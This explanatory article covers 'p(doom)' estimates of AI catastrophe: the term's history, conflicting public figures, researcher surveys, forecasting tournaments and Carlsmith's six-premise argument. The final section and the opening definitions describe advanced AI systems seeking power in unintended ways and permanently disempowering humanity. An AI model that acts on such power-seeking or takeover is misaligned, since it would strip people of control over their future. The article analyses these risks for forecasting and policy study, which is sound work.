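# P(doom): using a probability of AI catastrophe to make decisions

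## What p(doom) means and how the term came into use

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Researchers, company executives and journalists usually state their p(doom) as a percentage, ranging from nearly zero to nearly 100. The term started on an internet forum, among people who like to discuss risks as probabilities, and since 2023 it has become a common shorthand for how dangerous somebody thinks AI is.

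People also use these numbers to argue about what governments, companies and individuals should do. Some hold that even a small p(doom) calls for strong caution, while others hold that a fairly high one is worth accepting for AI's potential benefits. Still others think the numbers aren't good enough to guide policy, or that policy needs a different number. All of these arguments depend on what p(doom) measures, which the term itself doesn't specify.

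### The event, the deadline and the conditions

"Doom" need not involve anyone's death. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow for eventual recovery, from existential risks, which allow no recovery. Their existential risks include extinction, permanent disempowerment by advanced AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. An irreversible AI takeover would therefore normally count as existential even if nobody died, but a disaster that killed two billion people would not if the survivors could rebuild.

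People mean different things by "doom". Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people can therefore appear to disagree when they don't, or the reverse. A reader of the forum LessWrong gave the example of Alice and Bob, who both think disempowerment very likely and extinction unlikely. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90% because she counts disempowerment. Bob puts his at 5% because he counts only deaths, and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge, but he expects them to lose control and doesn't much mind.

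That comment was posted under Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), in which he argues that people should drop the term. King lists some of the questions it can stand for, such as whether AI will kill everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. Other versions are conditional, such as whether we would die shortly after someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). King argues that these versions call for different arguments. Doubt that present methods will ever lead to AGI is a reason for a low overall probability, but it has no bearing on what would happen if AGI did arrive.

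A p(doom) estimate also depends on how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe, though this assumption often goes unstated. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead a team at OpenAI, gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, taking into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. He put the chance at about 50% if nobody made any effort, but warned that "no effort" is hard to define and may not be a coherent assumption.

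An invented forecaster, Nadia, shows how far one set of beliefs can stretch. She thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work in time for it to matter before 2100. If that happens, she gives a 6% chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 and a further 14% chance that humanity survives but is permanently disempowered by then. Without such AI she sees no danger of this kind. For any event that can only follow from such AI, the overall probability is

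P(event) = P(such AI) × P(event, given such AI).

| What someone asks Nadia | Her answer | Working |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% | 0.50 × 0.06 |
| How likely is AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 10% | 0.50 × (0.06 + 0.14) |
| If someone builds such AI, how likely is an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% | 0.06 + 0.14 |

Three journalists could report Nadia's p(doom) as 3%, 10% and 20%, and each would have quoted her accurately. If a fourth asked about the risk by 2030, and Nadia saw only a 2% chance of such AI arriving by then, her answer couldn't be higher than 2%, however pessimistic she was about the rest of the century. All of her answers also assume the amount of safety work she expects, and would be higher if she assumed less.

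### What kind of probability this is, and what it is for

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. It can't be calculated from how often AI catastrophes have happened in the past. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that someone with a p(doom) of 20% is not claiming that doom has happened in 20% of some set of earlier cases. People use subjective probabilities all the time. A woman might say she is 70% sure that her brother will come to dinner on Friday, based on what she knows about him, his job and the trains. If he phones to say that he is stuck at work, she lowers the number. A friend who knows less about him might say 40%, and neither of them has necessarily made a mistake.

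These estimates can be imprecise. Christiano wrote that he might answer the same question with 50%, 66% or 33% on different days, mostly without having learned anything new, and told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

People want a number because they need probabilities to calculate an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that parking costs $4 and that a driver who doesn't pay runs a 5% risk of a $60 fine. Going by money alone, the expected cost of not paying is 0.05 × $60, or $3, so not paying saves the driver $1 on average. If the risk is 10%, the expected cost is $6 and paying is cheaper. The two options cost the same at a risk of about 6.7%. A driver who knows only that the risk is between 20% and 60% can still tell that paying is cheaper, because that whole range is above 6.7%.

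Arguments from p(doom) to policy often multiply the probability of catastrophe by the loss of humanity's future, then weigh the result against the benefits of AI or the downsides of restraining it. The result depends heavily on how p(doom) is defined. A 20% chance of extinction involves a different loss from a 20% chance of some lasting loss of control. If the probability assumes that AGI has already arrived, it must also be multiplied by the probability of AGI arriving to give an overall risk.

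### From a forum comment to a common term

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated", and suggested that predicting the end of the world is a good way to get attention. He was writing about predictions of doom in general, not just those about AI. His examples included the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists had kept at a few minutes to midnight for decades, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of one half in his book *Our Final Century*. Tyler used the term again in 2010, this time about AI, to warn readers against taking their p(doom) from an organisation that raises money by talking about doom.

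The next known use was in late 2021, by the AI researcher Rohin Shah in a published discussion of AI risk. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, follows a 2023 *New York Times* article in tracing the term to 2009. It credits the term's later popularity to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

The term reached the wider public in 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that March, and in the following months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI, began to warn publicly about where it might lead. Interviewers started routinely asking people for their p(doom).

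King also complained that by January 2024 asking the question, or answering it with a high number, had become a way to show which side one was on as well as to exchange information. People worried about AI were pleased when someone powerful used their term, and their opponents made fun of it. King recommended that people talking to the general public simply say that AI is risky, and that people comfortable with probability spell out the event they mean.

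The LessWrong post *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends asking people for their p(doom) as a quick way to find out what a conversation should be about. If an employee of an AI company answers "80%", the two people already agree about the overall situation and can go straight to discussing what the employee ought to do. An employee who answers "less than 1%" needs to hear the basic arguments first. This is a reasonable defence of using the question to open a conversation, but it does little to justify quoting the number later, when nobody can ask the speaker what they meant.

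### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage.

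The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In his reply, he agreed with Coxon that the company's staff believe AI could kill all humans, and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a follow-up, he wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* attributed the resignation to Coxon and the figure to Hubinger.

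A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, described a different event. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes him as writing that developers believe the technology could cause extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. He gave no percentage either.

Other reports conflated these statements. L'Express wrote that Coxon was convinced of a 10% probability that AI would kill all humans within ten years. The Irish Times attributed a chance of more than 10% to a "whistleblower" researcher at Anthropic, apparently Coxon, and changed the deadline to the next football World Cup, in 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, correctly attributed the estimate to Hubinger but changed "more than 10%" to 10% and added the condition "without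 proper safeguards", which his sentence does not contain.

The 2030 deadline probably comes from the word "decade". Coxon's "by the end of the decade" points to about 2030, the reading also given in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. The difference is easy to miss, and it changes the forecast a lot. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over Hubinger's ten years would mean about 4% by the 2030 World Cup, and a 10% risk by the World Cup would mean about 24% over the ten years. Hubinger's risk can't be constant, because it depends on when superintelligence arrives, so nobody can work out his figure for 2030 from what he wrote.

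Because of the added condition, a reader who sees "10% without proper safeguards" may also suppose that safeguards would lower the figure and that 10% is the worst case. Hubinger's figure was a minimum, had no condition attached, and covered only extinction. If he also thinks that AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone, his probability of an existential catastrophe is higher than his probability of extinction.

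### Some public estimates

Published lists of p(doom) figures tend to omit the event each figure refers to and its deadline. Grey and Segerie's list ranges from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen without giving either detail for anyone, although they do warn that both vary. The figures below include at least the event, as far as the speaker specified one.

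| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | within ten years | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | "doom", not further defined | none reported | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 25% |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | none reported | under 0.01% |
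| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none reported | about 20% |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | most humans die | within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | humanity irreversibly damages its future | within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Only Hubinger's estimate has a fixed end date. Christiano's covers a period that starts when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His 46% is the sum of a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that humanity ruins its prospects during a period of very fast change in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. Grey and Segerie print this figure next to Bengio's 20%, which makes Christiano look more than twice as worried, but it is unclear whether Bengio meant to include all of these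 outcomes.

Hinton has given two numbers for what looks like the same question. In June 2024 he said that his own view put the risk above 50%, but that he lowered this to 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of people who disagreed with him. Scribner reports that when Hinton repeated the lower range on CNN in August 2026, he called any such estimate "just making a wild guess".

Careful wording would clear up much of this, and surveys and forecasting panels already help somewhat by asking everyone the same question. It would still be unclear whether anyone can know the probability of an event that has never happened well enough for the difference between 3% and 20% to mean something. Even a known p(doom) might not settle what to do, because the same choice could be best across a wide range of probabilities, as with the driver and the fine. It may also be the wrong number to ask for, since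 someone deciding on a policy needs to know how much that policy would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

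## Estimating the risk by asking people: surveys, panels and tournaments

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk, so most published estimates come from asking people. Forecasting researchers use the word "elicitation" for any procedure that gets people to state their probabilities. It can be as simple as a survey in which a researcher types in a number, or as elaborate as a tournament in which forecasters argue for months and can win money for performing well. The resulting figure depends on whom the organizers ask, how they word the question, what they pay for, and how they combine hundreds of answers.

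### The case for asking

In *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys she runs at the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that guessing about the future is unavoidable. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it has guessed at the benefits and harms, whether or not anyone wrote the guess down. Similarly, a driver who never pays for parking and never thinks about inspectors is acting as if the chance of a fine were below 6.7%. Where no trustworthy model exists, Grace prefers the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

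Stating the guesses as numbers also has practical advantages. Two officials who agree that a risk is "serious" may discover that one means 1% and the other 40%. An organiser can combine many people's numbers, which helps if their mistakes partly cancel out, and can check who was right when a deadline passes. The economist Tim Harford, in a newspaper column of September 2026, credits this approach to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed that expert pundits were often too vague to be held to account, and so asked for forecasts of something measurable by a set deadline.

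A common way of scoring a forecast is to square its distance from what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If she believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would raise it to 0.25. She does best by saying what she believes, which is why organisers like rules of this kind.

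Harford observes that waiting to see who was right is no use when the event is the death of everyone. Even if the deadline passes safely, someone who said 3% and someone who said 0.3% get almost the same score, with both penalties below 0.001. Organisers can only score forecasts of smaller disasters and nearer dates, and hope that people who do well on those are also better at judging the bigger ones.

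Grace also argues that surveys can be useful even if their numbers are inaccurate. As long as the respondents are sincere, a survey can show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People have often claimed that nobody in the field is, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. But she thinks rough estimates should usually prompt more careful analysis, rather than action on the exact figures.

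### Turning many answers into one

Suppose that five people give AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 17.2%. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds instead. They convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability, which here is 4.4%.

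| The five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| The most worried person says 90% instead | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| The least worried person says 0.0001% instead | 5% | 17.2% | 1.1% |

Neither change affects the median. This protects it from jokes and typing errors, but it also means the median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. The mean depends mostly on the high answers, while the geometric mean is sensitive to very low ones and becomes zero if even one answer is exactly zero.

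Someone who wants to know what a typical respondent thinks should look at the median. Someone who has to make a decision should use the mean if she considers each of the five respondents equally likely to have the right view, because her own probability is then the average of theirs. Organisers normally put the median in the headline. In surveys about AI, it tends to be much lower than the mean because a minority of respondents give very large numbers.

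Medians also can't be added, multiplied or divided like one person's probabilities. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 6%, and the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 20%, 5% and 8% respectively. The medians are 4% and 8%, which suggests that AI accounts for half of the danger. But the forecasters themselves attribute 5%, 80% and 75% of the danger to AI, so the median share is 75%.

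### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. People quote the 2023 survey most. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and one journal). They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded.

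The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people who were already worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. The team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, got many more responses from the paid group, and then extended the offer to everybody. Respondents were paid for taking part, and a careful answer earned no more than a careless one. The main extinction question had no deadline, so the team would have had no way to tell the two apart.

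Each participant received one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The event in all three was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause and the deadline.

| What causes the event | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
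| Human inability to control future advanced AI | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Random assignment makes the three groups samples of the same population, so if the median researcher gives the event 5% within a century, the median with no deadline must be at least 5%, because anything that happens within a century also happens eventually. Grace uses this reasoning to justify the summary that the median AI researcher sees a risk of at least 5%. The higher median for loss of control is odd, since extinction through loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. It suggests that the wording of the questions matters a good deal.

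Nearly everyone was also asked about the long-run effects on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were told to assume that it will exist at some point and to divide 100% among the possible effects. The median probability given to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Of those asked, 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

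These results don't show how many researchers expect people to die. AI Impacts included disempowerment in the question to cover anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. Grace acknowledges that the share of answers referring to literal extinction is unclear and may be low, since some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments. Headlines that call the result a 5% chance of extinction therefore go beyond what the survey asked.

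AI Impacts uses medians for its headline forecasts of how high-level machine intelligence will affect humanity, but means for its forecasts of when it will arrive. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fits a smooth curve to these points, which gives a probability for every year, and then averages the curves of all respondents. In the 2023 survey the averaged curve reached 50% in 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

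### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts fielded the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. Removing people who had been invited by mistake left 1,580. On the version of the extinction question with no deadline and no mention of control, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

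The median doubled in fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, but researchers became only somewhat more worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, with few answers between 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose by only two percentage points. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version of the question, and 51% in 2024 for all three versions combined.

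According to the commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of the researchers in 2024 answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. The 10% and 25% figures fit those in Portfolio, where 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The 1% figure has no such confirmation, but it is plausible. In 2023, the upper and lower quartiles for the same question were 19 points apart and the median was 5%, which is consistent with quartiles of 1% and 20%.

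Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and the quartiles do span a very wide range, from 1% to 25%. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, and half of the researchers fall outside it. A single figure of 10% correctly describes the middle of the distribution, but hardly anyone would guess from it how far the answers extend on both sides.

The result also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk answered a slightly reworded version of the question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about AI risk already, and the change in wording may also have affected their answers. AI Impacts avoids most of this selection problem by writing to everyone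 on a list, but it still hears only from those who choose to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey can't show whether its respondents would change their minds if they heard a good argument from the other side. To find out, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two.

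The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read a summary of another team's arguments and made its final forecasts.

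The reward scheme was more ambitious than AI Impacts' flat $50. The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions with near deadlines. For questions about 2100, they had to reward things they could observe much sooner, so they chose persuasion and skill at predicting other forecasters' answers. Rewarding persuasion gave participants a reason to write explanations that might change somebody's mind.

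The second kind of reward, reciprocal scoring, depends on how well a forecaster predicts other forecasters' answers. Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, expects the experts' median to be 4%, and enters both numbers. If the experts' median turns out to be 3%, the organisers can score her second number without waiting for 2100. To do well she has to understand the experts' arguments, even if she rejects them. And if she believes the other forecasters are careful and looking for the truth, thinking hard about the question herself is one way to predict their answers.

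Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that everyone shares. If all the participants wrongly thought the risk was tiny, they would predict each other's answers perfectly and still be paid. People who are good at predicting others' answers also tend to make better short-range forecasts, which is some evidence that the method picks out good judgement. Nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts for the end of the century.

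The tournament used two events. The first was human extinction, and the second was a global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. At today's population that is about 800 million people. The median final forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |

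The experts' median forecast was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and about six times for global catastrophe. In both groups, the median for extinction was a quarter or less of the median for global catastrophe. Dividing one median by another is only a rough comparison, but both groups evidently thought that most such catastrophes would leave survivors. A reader who mistook either group's catastrophe figure for an extinction forecast would overstate that group's forecast at least fourfold.

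The experts and superforecasters exchanged long written arguments for months, with money on offer for persuading one another, but this did surprisingly little to narrow the gap between them. If the experts had simply known facts that the superforecasters hadn't heard, or the superforecasters had understood probability in a way that the experts didn't, the discussion should have closed some of the gap.

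The disagreement led to another project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out what they disagreed about. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in the field.

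### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In each wave, the institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public a new set of questions, and they explain their forecasts in writing. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

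LEAP asked about the tournament's global catastrophe again, but this time the forecasters had to assume a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of a global catastrophe caused by AI:

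| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from a very small starting point. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some thought smaller disasters would first frighten governments into taking precautions.

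These are conditional forecasts, so the table alone isn't enough to calculate the median expert's overall probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. That would also require knowing how likely each expert considers the slow scenario, the rapid scenario and everything in between.

An earlier LEAP result, a 23% forecast for the rapid scenario, can't be used as one of these missing weights. It is the share of the panel that the average expert expected to say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled that scenario. *Introducing LEAP* at first presented it as a simple probability, but the Forecasting Research Institute restored the original question's wording after readers criticised this. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that the other 77% of panellists would choose something else. LEAP asks questions in this form because "rapid progress" is a matter of judgement, and the panel's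 later opinion at least provides something to score. Multiplying the 10% in the table by 23% would not give a meaningful result.

LEAP's experts also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for catastrophes caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent and then took the median, which avoids the mistake described earlier of dividing one median by another. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Respondents who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to disaster, including those people usually list separately. Those who attributed a small share to AI treated other dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

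Forecasts of much smaller events were far higher. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts on this question, whereas in the tournament they were less pessimistic. Their low extinction forecasts therefore seem to reflect doubt that a serious accident would lead to the end of humanity, more than a general reluctance to believe that AI will do harm.

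Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplied by the experts' 62%, these give overall chances of very roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The main advantage of these forecasts is that the institute will be able to score them within the forecasters' working lives. But 50 deaths are enough to meet the lower threshold, and a global catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people, so a good record on the smaller event would be limited evidence about the larger one.

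Other studies use the word "catastrophic" for events of an intermediate size. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from the present to five years ahead, and judged that 18 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. An expert thinking only of an expensive financial crash could therefore agree with that result and still answer 0.08% to LEAP's question about 2030.

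### Forecasts made by AI systems

Panels of people are slow and expensive, and AI systems have recently become good enough at forecasting to substitute for them. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest with questions that resolve within months, such as whether an American state will restrict data centre construction. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. These systems use language models to read the news and weigh evidence much as a human forecaster would, but they work faster and read more widely.

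Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast the harm that AI will cause. According to Harford, its questions cover losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of 10% of the world's population. In September 2026 the AI systems put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe of the largest size at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

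Including smaller losses is sensible because people can check those forecasts sooner. If AI disasters that kill a thousand people happen more or less often than the systems predicted, people can adjust their trust in the forecasts of larger losses. AI forecasters can also answer all the questions again whenever the news changes, which a panel of busy experts would be unlikely to agree to do.

Harford doesn't say which systems AIRO uses or how it combines their answers, and both affect how much weight the figures deserve. Human forecasters have different backgrounds, but runs of one language model all share the same training, so averaging them removes random variation between runs but leaves any mistake the model makes every time. AI systems also haven't been shown to forecast well on unusual questions like these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes whether they can as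 the main open question for researchers, now that the systems match the best humans on ordinary questions.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, with no deadline. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human researchers. The models may agree because they learn from overlapping collections of text, rather than because they are right. Those collections probably include many articles about what AI researchers said in these surveys. If so, the models' 10% partly repeats the human 10%, and counting it as 241 further opinions would be a mistake.

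### Which of these figures can be compared

In the table below, "extinction or disempowerment" is the event in the AI Impacts question, and "global catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. AI is the cause in every row.

| Project | Event | Deadline | Respondents | When asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | extinction or disempowerment | none | AI researchers | October 2023 | 5% |
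| AI Impacts | extinction or disempowerment | none | AI researchers | December 2024 | 10% |
| AI Impacts | extinction or disempowerment | within 100 years | AI researchers | October 2023 | 5% |
| Persuasion tournament | extinction | 2100 | AI experts | 2022 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament | extinction | 2100 | superforecasters | 2022 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion tournament | global catastrophe | 2100 | AI experts | 2022 | 12% |
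| Persuasion tournament | global catastrophe | 2100 | superforecasters | 2022 | 2.1% |
| LEAP | global catastrophe, if progress is slow | 2100 | AI experts | May–June 2026 | 2% |
| LEAP | global catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 2100 | AI experts | May–June 2026 | 10% |
| LEAP | global catastrophe, if progress is slow | 2050 | AI experts | May–June 2026 | 1% |
| LEAP | global catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 2050 | AI experts | May–June 2026 | 5% |
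| AIRO | global catastrophe | 2050 | AI systems | September 2026 | under 5% |
| LEAP | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | AI experts | May–June 2026 | 62% |

The tournament's expert and superforecaster figures are the most comparable, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time under the same rules. The two AI Impacts figures without a deadline are nearly as comparable, because AI Impacts kept the wording and recruited from the same six venues, though a smaller proportion of people replied the second time. LEAP's slow and rapid figures for the same deadline can also be compared, since only the assumption about progress changes.

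AIRO's figure for 2050 is roughly comparable with LEAP's. The event and the deadline match, and a figure under 5% is compatible with the experts' 1% and 5%. But AIRO's forecast, as Harford reports it, isn't conditional on any particular speed of progress, so the figures could be similar even if they rest on different expectations of how fast AI will develop.

The tournament's 12% and LEAP's 10% are estimates for the same event by the same deadline, but they come from different experts, and LEAP's applies only if progress is rapid. The lower figure may therefore reflect whom the institute recruited rather than experts becoming less worried since 2022.

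The AI Impacts figures can't be compared with any of the others. A researcher who expects AI to take permanent control without killing anyone should give a high answer to AI Impacts and a low one to both the tournament and LEAP. Someone who expects a terrible war fought with AI weapons, followed by recovery, should give a low answer to AI Impacts and a high one to the question about global catastrophe.

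## Estimating the risk by breaking the argument into steps

Instead of asking for a single number, a forecaster can write out how an AI catastrophe would come about as a chain of claims, give each claim a probability, and multiply. This extends the two-step multiplication behind Nadia's figures. For three claims the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier claims are true. Suppose a man planning a picnic thinks Saturday has a 60% chance of being dry, and that his sister is 90% likely to come if it is dry and 15% likely if it rains. The chance of a dry picnic with his sister is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Her overall chance of coming is 60%, and multiplying by that instead would give only 36%.

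The probabilities in such a chain are still judgements, as they are in a survey. But breaking the argument into steps lets readers see which claim they disagree with, substitute their own probability, and see how much the final estimate changes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out a chain of steps that other forecasters have often reused. It covers only disasters in which people lose control of AI systems that then take power for themselves by 2070, not those in which people use AI against each other.

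The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Probability that all premises so far are true |
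|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
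| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress. He doesn't defend it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. Someone who is certain that APS systems will arrive in time can replace it with 100%, which raises the final answer to 7.9%.

He gave the second premise 80% because planning and an understanding of the world seem useful for so many tasks people want AI to do. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do those tasks just as well.

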